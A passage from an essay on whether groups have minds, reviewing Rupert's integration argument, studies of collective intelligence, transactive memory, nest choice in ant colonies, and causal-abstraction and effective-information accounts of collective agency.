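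The shared part also has to be relevant. If models of a court and a judge shared only a term for total mass, this would not show that courts think. Better evidence might come from a model of how a person revises an estimate as new information arrives. Suppose economists could apply it to companies by adding a term for the time reports take to reach head office. If less reliable information then slowed the revisions of both people and companies, as the shared part of the models predicted, realists would have good reason to say that both have something like beliefs.

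### Measuring an integrated system

To use the test on cognition in general, we need a model of human cognition to start from. Rupert argues that nearly all successful approaches in cognitive science distinguish a fairly stable set of mechanisms from passing influences on behaviour. A person's visual system helps her to drive, cook and play chess, while a corkscrew helps her with one task. He identifies the cognitive system with the stable set, whose mechanisms work together in many overlapping combinations. He defines this kind of integration in seven steps:

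1. Take all the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to any of the subject's intelligent behaviour, and form every possible set of two or more.
2. Divide each set into two parts in every possible way. For each form of behaviour, find the probability that one part contributes, given that the whole of the other part does.
3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
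5. Count how often each mechanism appears in the sets above the gap, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
6. Find the gap between mechanisms that appear often and those that do not.
7. The mechanisms above this second gap make up the cognitive system.

Rupert illustrates the steps with someone walking around obstacles. He considers four mechanisms. One detects edges, one works out distance from the difference between the images in the two eyes, one works out shape from shading, and one controls movement. They produce 50 conditional probabilities:

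| Mechanisms in the set | Number of sets | Probabilities for each set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| All sets | 11 | | 50 |

A set of two mechanisms gives two probabilities because either mechanism can be the one whose contribution we take as given. With *n* mechanisms there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 probabilities, so ten would give 57,002 for a single form of behaviour. Rupert does not expect anyone to do the whole calculation. The steps are meant to define integration.

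In the example, when shape-from-shading contributes, the probability that edge detection does too is close to one. When motor control contributes, the probability that shape-from-shading does too is lower, because people can find their way around a familiar room in the dark. But when both motor control and edge detection contribute, the person is almost certainly using her eyes, so the probability that shape-from-shading contributes is high again. All four mechanisms therefore appear in many sets above the gap, although motor control appears in fewer than the others.

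A corkscrew might appear in many high-ranking sets for opening bottles but in none for anything else, so it would probably fall below the second gap, while a phone that its owner used constantly for many purposes might not. None of the steps requires the mechanisms to be inside one body, so the parts of an organisation could qualify.

Rupert also describes how a group might pass a modified version. Social scientists might find a stable set of parts in an organisation, but find that conditional probabilities do not capture well how these parts go together. They could instead take the parts in threes and measure how much one part's contribution changes the probability that the other two contribute.

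For example, suppose that a company's finance and engineering departments both work on 10% of all its projects, but on 40% of those that involve the legal department. That 40% might be too low to rank highly on the original measure, but it is four times the overall rate, which could rank highly on the new measure. Since the two measures differ only slightly, the company would have a cognitive system, though of a different species from a person's.

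### Why Rupert remains doubtful

Rupert constructs this argument for the realists but doubts that it succeeds. One problem is that the measure is too permissive. Almost any lasting system has parts that work together more regularly than they do with passing influences, and some measure of probability will pick them out. The stomach, liver and pancreas, for example, work together in different combinations to digest different foods. The original measure excludes them only because its first step mentions intelligent behaviour, and the other steps have nothing specifically to do with thought.

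Rupert therefore treats integration as necessary for cognition but not sufficient. We could also require a cognitive system to use representations, or to have memories and perceptions, but each added requirement makes it harder for typical groups to qualify. Wringe raises a related doubt about Huebner's examples, each of which seems to depend on highly specific mechanisms. If so, there may be few general truths even about groups that do have minds, and little reason to classify them as the same kind of thing as people.

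The other problem is flexibility. Cognitive scientists want to explain how one person can do many different things and switch between them at the right time. The US Supreme Court decides cases, a basketball team plays basketball, and neither does much else as a group. Rupert compares such groups to specialised AI systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. He adds that a group's members are nearly always much more flexible than the group, whereas a person can do far more than any specialised part of her brain. A group therefore looks to him like a specialised tool that intelligent people have built together.

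This objection is strong against courts and teams but weaker against governments and large companies. A government can run schools, negotiate treaties and fight epidemics, and move money and staff between these tasks as its priorities change. No official could do all of this alone, but governments lack some abilities that any official has, such as telling a joke or comforting a child.

Rupert concedes that the contrast between members and groups may not by itself count against realism. In *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, Goldstone and Theiner (2017) argue that intelligent people can be the interacting parts of intelligent groups, so the members' abilities do not make group cognition unnecessary. This is a good reply to the idea that a mind can have only simple parts, but it does not show that any particular group is flexible enough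 to have a mind.

In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes a case he observed in which a large ship lost the use of an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a chaotic period of trying different arrangements, the navigation team settled into a new division of labour that worked well. Hutchins argues that parts of this arrangement arose without anyone planning them, as each person adapted to the task in front of them. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

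Theiner thinks that such breakdowns are better evidence of group cognition than routine navigation is. The team showed one sort of flexibility by finding a new way to do its job, but it did not switch to a different job, and Rupert requires both abilities. A sceptic can also say that nobody discovered the new division of labour until someone noticed it. Ludwig makes a similar point about people who wear an efficient network of paths into a lawn by walking across it. They did not solve the problem of designing an efficient network if none of them was trying to design one. The sailors shared the goal of locating the ship, which makes theirs a better case than the footpaths, but each of them had that goal individually.

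Rupert leaves realists one promising line of research. A flexible system may have to be built from many parts that work together in overlapping combinations. If so, his measure would identify something important about cognition after all, and it would be worth looking for the same structure in groups.

### Can both of Rupert's objections be right?

Rupert's doubts about similarity are in tension with his argument from parsimony. Within-domain elimination applies to a court's belief only if that belief is the same kind of state as a judge's belief, and the doubts about similarity suggest that it is not. If the two differ in kind, the judges' beliefs do not make the court's state surplus, just as the beliefs of people in a crowd do not make the crowd's density surplus.

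Rupert can avoid contradicting himself by presenting the objections as alternatives. If realists are right that group and individual mental states are the same kind of thing, the court's belief is surplus. If they are wrong, realism is false by definition. Rupert doesn't have to decide whether they are right, because either way the court has no belief of its own.

If the court's belief is surplus, we should drop it from our account of what exists. But if the court's state is merely of a different kind, it may be real and explain much of what the court does, and our only mistake was to call it a belief. So the combined argument threatens realism about group *beliefs*, but not the claim that groups have states of their own that help explain what they do. Huebner's position is close to this second alternative. He avoids ascribing to groups the capacities that their members already use to do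 the group's computing, and he accepts that the groups left after this restriction are hardly believers.

The tweak-and-extend test also allows the intermediate possibility that group cognition and human cognition are two species of one broader kind. Even if group states were the same kind of thing as the members' states, that alone would not make them surplus, as the comparison with a table's mass showed.

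Rupert's own example, the harmonic oscillator, gives a closer parallel. Suppose we hang two identical pendulums side by side and join them with a weak spring. Each pulls on the other, so their individual motions become complicated. But the sum of their distances from rest follows the simple pendulum equation, and so does the difference, with a larger ω. Physicists call these two patterns *normal modes*. By Rupert's test, the modes are harmonic oscillators, just as the pendulums are, and the pendulums' motions completely determine them.

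Physicists do not reject normal modes as surplus. They would be wrong only to add the energy of the modes to the energy of the pendulums and spring, since that would count the same energy twice. If a court's belief is related to its judges' attitudes in this way, it can be real and of the same kind as theirs, but it is not a further cause alongside them. A redundant realist could accept this.

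## What do experiments show about capacities that belong to the group?

Psychologists and biologists have looked for abilities that appear when the members of a group work together and that predict how well the group will do next. They have studied teams solving puzzles, couples memorising facts and ant colonies choosing nests.

### What an experiment would have to show

It is not enough for a realist that a group outperforms its members. Suppose that some measurement of a group, *G*, predicts an outcome. The members' own traits might explain why, as might the way they interact or divide the work. The test is whether *G* still improves the prediction once we take these into account. Researchers can check this with a regression, which estimates what each factor adds when we hold the others fixed:

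outcome = *a* + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂(traits) + *b*₃(interaction) + *b*₄(division of labour)

If *b*₁ is close to zero, *G* adds no information to the other measurements. If it is large, *G* does add information, but this may be only because the other measurements are crude. Both sides agree that groups supervene on their members, so a complete description of the members would leave nothing for *G* to add. Real experiments have only a few rough figures, such as a test score or a count of speaking turns. A *b*₁ near zero is therefore clearer evidence against a group-level variable than a large *b*₁ is for one.

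Even a variable that passes may not be a mental state. A *group capacity* is something a group can do to a measurable standard. Twelve people standing in a line can pass 300 buckets of water an hour from a river to a fire, which none of them could do alone. The rate is a property of the line and depends on how far apart the people stand. But unlike a belief or an intention, it does not represent anything. Evidence for a group mental state would have to show that something about the group represents its surroundings or goals and guides what the group does.

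### General intelligence in groups

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the single score that best accounts for this pattern. They call this score *g*, for general intelligence, and it usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in people's results across a set of tests.

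In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups show the same pattern. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked for up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers call *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next factor accounted for 18%.

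Each group then played checkers against a computer. The correlation between *c* and the checkers score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18 with the checkers score and 0.19 with *c*, and in a sample this small either figure could be due to chance. From these three correlations we can work out how much *c* contributes when we hold average intelligence fixed:

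(0.52 − 0.18 × 0.19) / (1 − 0.19²) ≈ 0.50

This is almost as high as the original correlation, so average intelligence explains very little of what *c* predicts.

The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and had similar results. Its final task was to design a building under strict rules. Groups with a higher *c* did significantly better at this, but groups with a higher average intelligence did not, even though more intelligent people did better when they worked alone.

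Woolley and colleagues also found that motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion did not predict *c*. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women were better at reading emotions.

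The regressions controlled for the members' intelligence but not for how they interacted, so they do not complete the test. A group in which everyone speaks may play better checkers because its members raise more ideas, and *c* may predict the checkers score partly because it reflects the same habit. The correlation of −0.41 between unequal speaking and *c* means that unequal speaking accounts for about a sixth of the variation in *c* (0.41² ≈ 0.17). The rest must come from something else, possibly including other habits that the researchers did not record.

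### Does the factor replicate?

Others doubt that *c* exists. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explains little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks. It also suggests that two statistical artefacts may have exaggerated the factor. One is low effort, because a few groups that stop trying will score badly on everything, which makes the tasks look related even if they draw on different abilities. The other is clustering in the data, because groups in the same cluster can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to ability.

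Woolley and her collaborators answered this criticism in 2018. They later published a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor that predicts performance on other tasks. But all the data came from a single set of tests developed at MIT, and the analysis left out published studies that had used other tests. Most of those studies had reached different conclusions.

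Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed a wider range of work. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced *c* in every attempt, but all the attempts by independent researchers had failed at least in part. The average correlation with performance on a separate task was 0.26 for *c* and 0.06 for the members' average intelligence. However, the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap, and all but one of the studies behind the higher figure came from Woolley's team. Earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for the members' intelligence, slightly higher than the figure for *c*.

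More recent studies differ on how many factors there are. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports tests of 85 students in 29 groups, in which two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled a familiar division in individual intelligence between solving new problems and using acquired knowledge. Neither predicted how well groups ranked the equipment they would need to survive on the moon, but with so few groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

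In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley also move away from a single ability. They analysed 22 studies with the same total number of groups as the 2021 paper, and found that a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning explains the data better than the alternatives they considered. The model did especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

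In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues come closest to the test. They gave 105 pairs of Australian students three kinds of problem with definite answers: choosing a product to match a customer's wishes, arithmetic questions that invite a wrong first answer, and visual puzzles. A single factor described the pairs' accuracy, as Woolley would expect. But this factor correlated at 0.65 with the members' own intelligence. The members' traits, the pair's mix of men and women and its pattern of turn-taking together explained 60% of the variation in the factor. The members' intelligence and confidence mattered most. Their skill at recognising emotions also helped, but equal turn-taking did not.

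The method may have strengthened this result. For two of the three kinds of problem, each person answered every question alone just before the pair discussed it, which must have tied the joint answers closely to what each member already thought. Pairs also have fewer ways of organising themselves than larger groups do. Some of the other 40% of the variation is probably measurement error, and some may reflect how well two particular people work together. To pass the test, this remainder would have to predict how the pair does on a new task, and Blanchard and colleagues did not examine whether it does.

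Even if *c* is real, realists and individualists can explain it differently. A realist can say that some groups have developed a collective memory, attention and reasoning of their own, which they bring to every task. For an individualist, the explanation can be that some groups have abler and more perceptive members, who listen to one another and give each job to the right person. Riedl and colleagues' results fit the individualist's explanation better, because the strongest predictor of *c* was how members collaborated, followed by their individual skill. Individualists already count interaction as part of the explanation, so few of them hold that a group is only as clever as its average member, which is the view a robust *c* would refute.

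We also couldn't infer what a group believes from its *c*. Two juries with the same score could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, just as two equally intelligent people can. Like *g*, *c* is a measure of capacity, and psychologists who measure a person's *g* already assume that the person has thoughts rather than infer it from the score.

Groups do not have a fixed advantage over individuals either. *The Task Space* assigned 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six on 20 different tasks. Depending on the task, groups performed from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. This is compatible with *c*, since some groups might still be better than others at nearly everything. But anyone who infers a group mind from superior performance has to explain why groups so often perform worse than the best individual.

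### Remembering who knows what

Collective memory has the longest history in this research. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of *transactive memory* in the 1980s to describe couples who rely on each other to remember things. One partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of when the car needs a service, and each knows to ask the other. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* describes such a system as having two parts, the members' own knowledge and their beliefs about who knows what. Researchers have since extended the idea to work teams and linked transactive memory to better performance.

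*Being one of us* presents the reading that a realist would prefer, in which long-term couples can jointly remember what neither partner can recall alone, and the two become parts of a larger whole. For instance, one partner might say that a restaurant was near a bridge, which reminds the other that it was in Porto, which reminds the first of the restaurant's name.

People usually recall less when they work together than when they work alone and combine their results. Suppose two people working alone each recall 12 words from a list, and seven of the words are the same. Between them they have 17 words. If they try to recall the list together, they typically produce fewer than 17, perhaps because each disrupts the other's train of thought. Psychologists call this loss *collaborative inhibition*. According to *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture,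 and Memory Monitoring*, it persists among strangers and acquaintances but disappears among couples and friends, possibly because people who know each other well divide the remembering between them.

Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested this division of labour in an experiment published in 1991. The participants had all been dating someone for at least three months. Some worked with their own partner, and others with a person from another couple. The pairs studied material on various topics without talking, and the researchers then tested each person alone. Without further instructions, the couples remembered more between them than the newly formed pairs did. But when the researchers told each person which topics to remember, the newly formed pairs did better.

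A realist could say that each couple already had a memory system with its own organisation, and that the researchers' instructions disrupted it. The members' own beliefs could also explain the result, because each partner had a good idea of what the other would remember. A woman who knows that her boyfriend follows football can skip the football questions and concentrate on the rest. If the researchers tell her to learn the football questions herself, both partners have to work against their habits, while strangers have no such habits to overcome.

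The design favours this second explanation. The partners did not talk while they studied or hear each other's answers, so any advantage they had must have come from what each already knew about the other. A sceptic could go further by describing an imaginary partner to a participant as if the partner were real. If the participant then skipped the topics in which the partner was supposedly an expert, her belief would be enough to produce the effect without an actual pair.

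The pair does have one feature that neither partner has alone, which is the fit between their expectations. The woman's decision to skip football helps only if her boyfriend learns it. But this fit is a relation between two people's beliefs, and it need not be a further belief held by the pair.

Transactive memory in teams is also hard to separate from the members' beliefs because of how researchers usually measure it. They use a questionnaire, which *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* adapts for couples, that asks people whether members have specialised knowledge, trust one another's knowledge and coordinate well. A team's score therefore summarises what its members think about one another. Even if the score predicts the team's performance, it cannot show that the team remembers anything apart from them.

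### How ant colonies choose a nest

In teams and couples, the members have beliefs about the task and about one another, so it is hard to find anything left for a group state to explain. Ant colonies are a better test case. *Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities, such as hollow acorns, and a colony whose nest is damaged has to choose a new one. Biologists can give the same choice to a whole colony and to a single ant.

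The biologists Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt gave ant colonies a standard test of rational choice. Many animals, including people, shift their preference towards one of two options when someone adds a *decoy*, a third option that is clearly worse than that one but not the other. This is irrational, because an inferior option should not affect the choice between the other two. Edwards and Pratt offered 26 colonies two nests with different advantages, and the colonies divided roughly evenly between them. Adding a decoy made no difference. In Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Pratt suggests that the colonies benefited from their members' ignorance. An ant typically knows of only one nest, so it cannot make the comparisons that mislead other animals.

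*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011), a later paper by Sasaki and Pratt, contrasts colonies with single ants. Decoys do influence ants that choose alone. Single ants also do badly when there are many options. In another experiment by Sasaki and Pratt, which Science News reported, ants chose between eight nests, four good and four poor. Lone ants chose a good nest only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Colonies did better, and each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests.

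Colonies do not always choose better than single ants, however. In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies were more likely than single ants to choose the better nest when the difference was small, but less likely when it was large.

The proposed mechanism explains both results. A scout that likes a nest leads other ants to it, and they judge it for themselves. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. Recruitment can turn a small difference in individual judgments into a large difference in numbers. Suppose that visitors accept nest A 60% of the time and nest B 50% of the time, and that each ant that accepts a nest brings two more visitors. Ten acceptances of A lead to 20 visits and 12 new acceptances, while ten acceptances of B lead to 20 visits and ten new acceptances. After ten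 rounds, A is gaining about 62 ants per round and B is still gaining ten.

The same feedback can also amplify bad luck. If several scouts happen to find a poor nest first, they may recruit so many ants that the colony settles there before other scouts find a much better one. A lone ant that visits both nests can easily tell when one is much better. According to National Geographic, colonies put less effort into comparing the options than single ants do.

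Biologists have asked how little each ant needs to do for this to work. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, modelled ants that never compare nests. Each ant recruits to a nest if its quality is above some threshold and otherwise keeps searching. The model was enough to reproduce how colonies choose. The simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* also use units that only accept or reject, and they reproduce both the advantage of groups on hard choices and their immunity to an inferior third option. The immunity makes sense because an ant that rejects the inferior nest hasn't compared it with the others, so it has no reason to change its opinion of them.

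Timing is further evidence that colonies and single ants decide differently. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) tested two models of choice on both. In one model, the chooser compares the options directly, which should make choosing between two nests slower than accepting one. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (January 2026) reports that single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are different, as expected if they compare them, whereas colonies take less time. So although a colony tends to end up in the better nest, it does not seem to choose it the way a single ant does.

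These experiments establish a group capacity more firmly than the research on *c* does. The colony's choice is not a sum of the choices its members would have made alone, whereas Rupert could explain the distribution of the great tits in his example by adding up their individual habits. But the capacity does not pass the test, since the models predict the colony's choice from the ants' thresholds and recruitment, without a further variable for the colony. Huebner would also deny that the colony has a mind if its behaviour results only from its members following simple rules.

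A realist can still point to a plausible candidate for a group state. The number of ants at a nest tends to rise with the nest's quality, and it determines where the colony moves. It can also be wrong about that quality, as when a poor nest becomes popular because ants started gathering there early. On List's thin definition of an agent, which requires states that depict the surroundings and guide action, this number might count as the colony's estimate of the nest's quality. Calling it an estimate would add nothing to the models, which already include the number of ants at each site, but it would describe what that number does.

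Rupert's razor is less effective here than it is against the beliefs of a court, because the ants seem to have no states of the same kind that would make the colony's unnecessary. An ant may represent the one nest it has visited in some simple way, but it does not represent how that nest compares with one it has never seen. If the relative numbers of ants at the two sites represent which nest is better, they do not duplicate anything in the ants. A sceptic therefore has to deny that the numbers represent anything, perhaps on the grounds that each ant responds only to the nest and to the nestmates it meets there. Removing ants from the favoured site would not settle the matter, because both sides would expect the colony to become less likely to move there. The realist would explain this by a change in the colony's estimate, and the sceptic by the fact that fewer ants are recruiting.

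## How can the explanatory work of a group-level model be measured?

When researchers have a detailed model of a group's members, they can check whether a simpler model of the group correctly predicts the effects of changes to those members. Biologists can do this for an ant colony, using a detailed model of its ants. Computer scientists have made this question precise, and others have tried to measure how much of the causal structure a simpler model captures.

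### Two routes to the same prediction

A simple model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one if it correctly predicts what interventions will do. An intervention is a change that someone makes from outside the system, such as banning an advertisement.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of a vote on a proposal. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, such as young single people. The campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, and members of the same group are equally likely to respond to an advertisement. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote. The simple model has only the number of yes votes in each group and which side won.

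Suppose the campaign runs the first advertisement. We can use the detailed model to work out how all 99 people vote and add up the votes in each group, or use the simple model to get the totals directly. The simple model is an abstraction if both methods always give the same result, or the same probabilities where chance is involved. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the definition to models that are slightly wrong.

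Whether a model passes depends on which interventions we allow. Beckers and Halpern allow changes only to the advertisements. If we also allowed bribing the third voter, the simple model would have no matching intervention, because setting one person's vote does not determine the group's total.

A model can also fail by grouping things that have different effects. Suppose a board has ten directors and the chair's vote breaks ties. A proposal with five yes votes then passes only if the chair voted yes. A model that recorded only the number of yes votes would make wrong predictions, so it would not be an abstraction.

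### When does a group count as one agent?

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply causal abstraction to groups of decision-makers. They worry that several AI systems might unintentionally come to act as a single agent, but their definitions also cover people. On their account, a group is a collective agent if a model that treats it as one goal-directed agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions on its members. The members need not think of themselves as a group.

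They first define a single agent. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes. Something is an agent with a given utility function if, whatever its circumstances, it follows a rule of behaviour that maximises its expected utility. This standard of rationality is called *best response*, and the framework allows others.

Under this definition, even a stone is an agent, because every action maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Describing the stone this way yields no predictions, so none can be false. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also follows different rules in at least two sets of circumstances.

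This excludes both the stone and an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat that switches on a heater below 20 degrees would switch on a cooler at the same temperature if someone installed one in the heater's place, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would change the rule.

Some empty cases still meet the condition. Imagine a device that switches to an arbitrary new rule whenever its surroundings change. It formally counts as a non-trivial agent, because its rule varies with its circumstances and it maximises the constant utility function, as everything does. To say anything informative about a group, we have to propose a utility function that some behaviour would fail to maximise, and then check that the group does not behave that way.

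Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes the rule it follows. The conditions are that the group model keeps full detail about whatever the group's choice responds to, and that every change in the model corresponds to some change among the members. The result seems to apply to the models in which each ant follows a fixed threshold. Such a colony moves to different nests in different surroundings but always follows the same rule, much like the thermostat.

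A shared goal is not enough to make two people a collective agent either, because it also matters how each of them reasons. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1. Both get two points if they both choose 1, one point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent choosing for both would pick 1 and 1. But if each expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may both keep choosing 0. The one-agent model does not allow for this, so by the best-response standard the pair is not a collective agent. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose 1, and the pair does qualify.

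### An actor and a critic

The framework's main worked example is the *actor-critic* system, a common design in machine learning. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither has the goal of getting the reward itself. A company would have a similar structure if a salesman cared only about his manager's forecasts of his sales, and the manager cared only about forecasting correctly.

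Suppose the actor can choose action A or action B. Action A leads to sunshine 30% of the time and B leads to sunshine 80% of the time. Otherwise it rains. A reward arrives 90% of the time in sunshine and 20% of the time in rain. An accurate critic then predicts:

- for A, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- for B, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The actor chooses B. Suppose someone intervenes so that the reward arrives 20% of the time in sunshine and 90% of the time in rain. The predictions become 0.69 for A and 0.34 for B, so the actor switches to A. A model with a single agent that maximises reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all such probabilities, so the one-agent model is an abstraction of the actor and critic.

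This resolves a puzzle about incentives. In this example, a standard method of analysis implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the weather, although the system as a whole seems to have one. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a one-agent model might also describe the system, but had not explained why such a model was legitimate.

The example shows how a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. But the goal follows from what the two members want and how they are connected, so a redundant realist can accept it.

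The result also depends on no one altering the critic. If an engineer changes the critic so that it assigns A too high a value, the actor will choose A even when B would bring more reward. The one-agent model cannot represent this intervention because it has no variable for the critic. Similarly, a model that treats a company as one agent has no variable for a secretary who misrecords a vote.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

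Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure how well different ways of voting turn a country into a single agent. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen had this utility function:

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. The number *a* measures how much the citizen gains from pollution at home, *b* how quickly that gain diminishes, and *d* how much the citizen suffers from the world total. These numbers differed between citizens. The interventions lowered *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

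The group model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, using *A*, *B* and *D* for the country's own numbers. A country that maximises this function chooses

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

So only two ratios matter. *A*/*B* is how much the country would pollute before any cutback, and *D*/*B* is how much it cuts back when the world total rises.

The researchers generally estimated *D*/*B* by changing the preferences of foreigners and observing how the country responded. They then trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into an appetite for each country, using 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 new ones for testing. The baseline for comparison always predicted the pollution levels from before any preferences changed.

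They tried three voting mechanisms:

- *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves.* Citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level of pollution that gives the highest total utility. A system of payments makes it in each citizen's interest to report honestly.
- *Median voting.* Each citizen names a level, and the country adopts the one in the middle.
- *Random dictator.* The country picks a citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

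The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

| Mechanism | Country model | Baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result follows from the mathematics. The sum of many functions of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² has the same form, in which *A* is the sum of the citizens' values of *a*, and so on. A country that maximises its citizens' total utility is therefore exactly the kind of agent the model assumes. The remaining error of 0.062 arises because the neural network learned the translation imperfectly.

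Median voting is more informative, because a country using it was not guaranteed to fit the model. The error was about twice as large but still far below the baseline.

The random dictator result is harder to interpret. Each dictator has a utility function of exactly the assumed form, so anyone who knew which citizens had been picked could predict the outcome perfectly. The network lacked that information, so its failure shows that the countries were unpredictable but not that they were disunited. A person who tossed a coin each morning to decide what to want that day would also do badly on this test. A fairer test would compare the predicted range of outcomes with the actual range, since the formal definition of abstraction compares probabilities.

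### How much does the simulation show?

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. They assume that every citizen is perfectly rational, that all citizens have utility functions of the same form, and that the interventions change a country's appetite but not how it responds to the world total. The last assumption is true for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting but may be false for the other two mechanisms.

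More fundamentally, the country model can fit any single outcome. Rearranging the formula for *q* gives *A*/*B* = 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*), so whatever pollution levels we observe, each country has some possible appetite that makes its level the best choice. One outcome therefore cannot count against the claim that countries are agents. The test is informative only because *D*/*B* must stay the same across cases and the network must predict cases it has not seen.

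Even so, the baseline is a weak comparison because it ignores the changes in citizens' preferences, while the network receives all of them. A better comparison would be a second network that predicts pollution directly from those changes, without assuming that countries maximise anything. If it did as well as the first, treating the countries as agents would not have improved the predictions.

The translation from citizens to countries is also very flexible, which can be a problem. Researchers use causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a neural network carries out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched untrained language models with random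 weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task.

Their theorem is about neural networks, so it does not show that the country model is empty. But it does suggest that we should consider the translation's simplicity as well as its accuracy. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the translation is very simple, since it only requires adding up the citizens' numbers.

Yet a simple translation also helps the individualist. We can say that the country does whatever gives its citizens the highest total utility, instead of saying what the country wants. Under median voting, it does what the citizen in the middle wants. These descriptions are as short as the ones that treat the country as an agent. Similarly, the statement that at least five directors voted yes explained the board's offer as well as the board's decision did.

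### Effective information

The simulation tests whether a group model agrees with a detailed one. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the bolder claim in 2013 that a less detailed model can sometimes capture more about what causes what. They called this *causal emergence*. They measured it using *effective information*, which is how much we learn, on average, about a system's next state from knowing its current state, if someone puts the system in each of its possible states equally often.

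*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states, which we can imagine as the four possible presidents of a club. Ann, Bob and Cat belong to one faction. If any of them is president this year, next year's president will be one of the three, each with probability 1/3. Dan belongs to a rival faction, and if he is president, he stays president.

In the detailed model, we make each person president a quarter of the time. All four are then equally likely to be president next year, so the uncertainty is 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we know that Dan is president now, no uncertainty remains. If one of the others is president, three successors are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

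The two-state model records only which faction holds the presidency. We put each faction in office half the time, which gives an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each faction always keeps the presidency, so knowing which one holds it now removes all the uncertainty about which will hold it next, and the effective information is 1 bit. This is higher than the score of the model that distinguishes Ann, Bob and Cat.

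### The critics' reply

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a "normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. The two calculations use different interventions. Ann's faction holds the presidency three quarters of the time if each person is put in office equally often, but only half the time in the two-state model.

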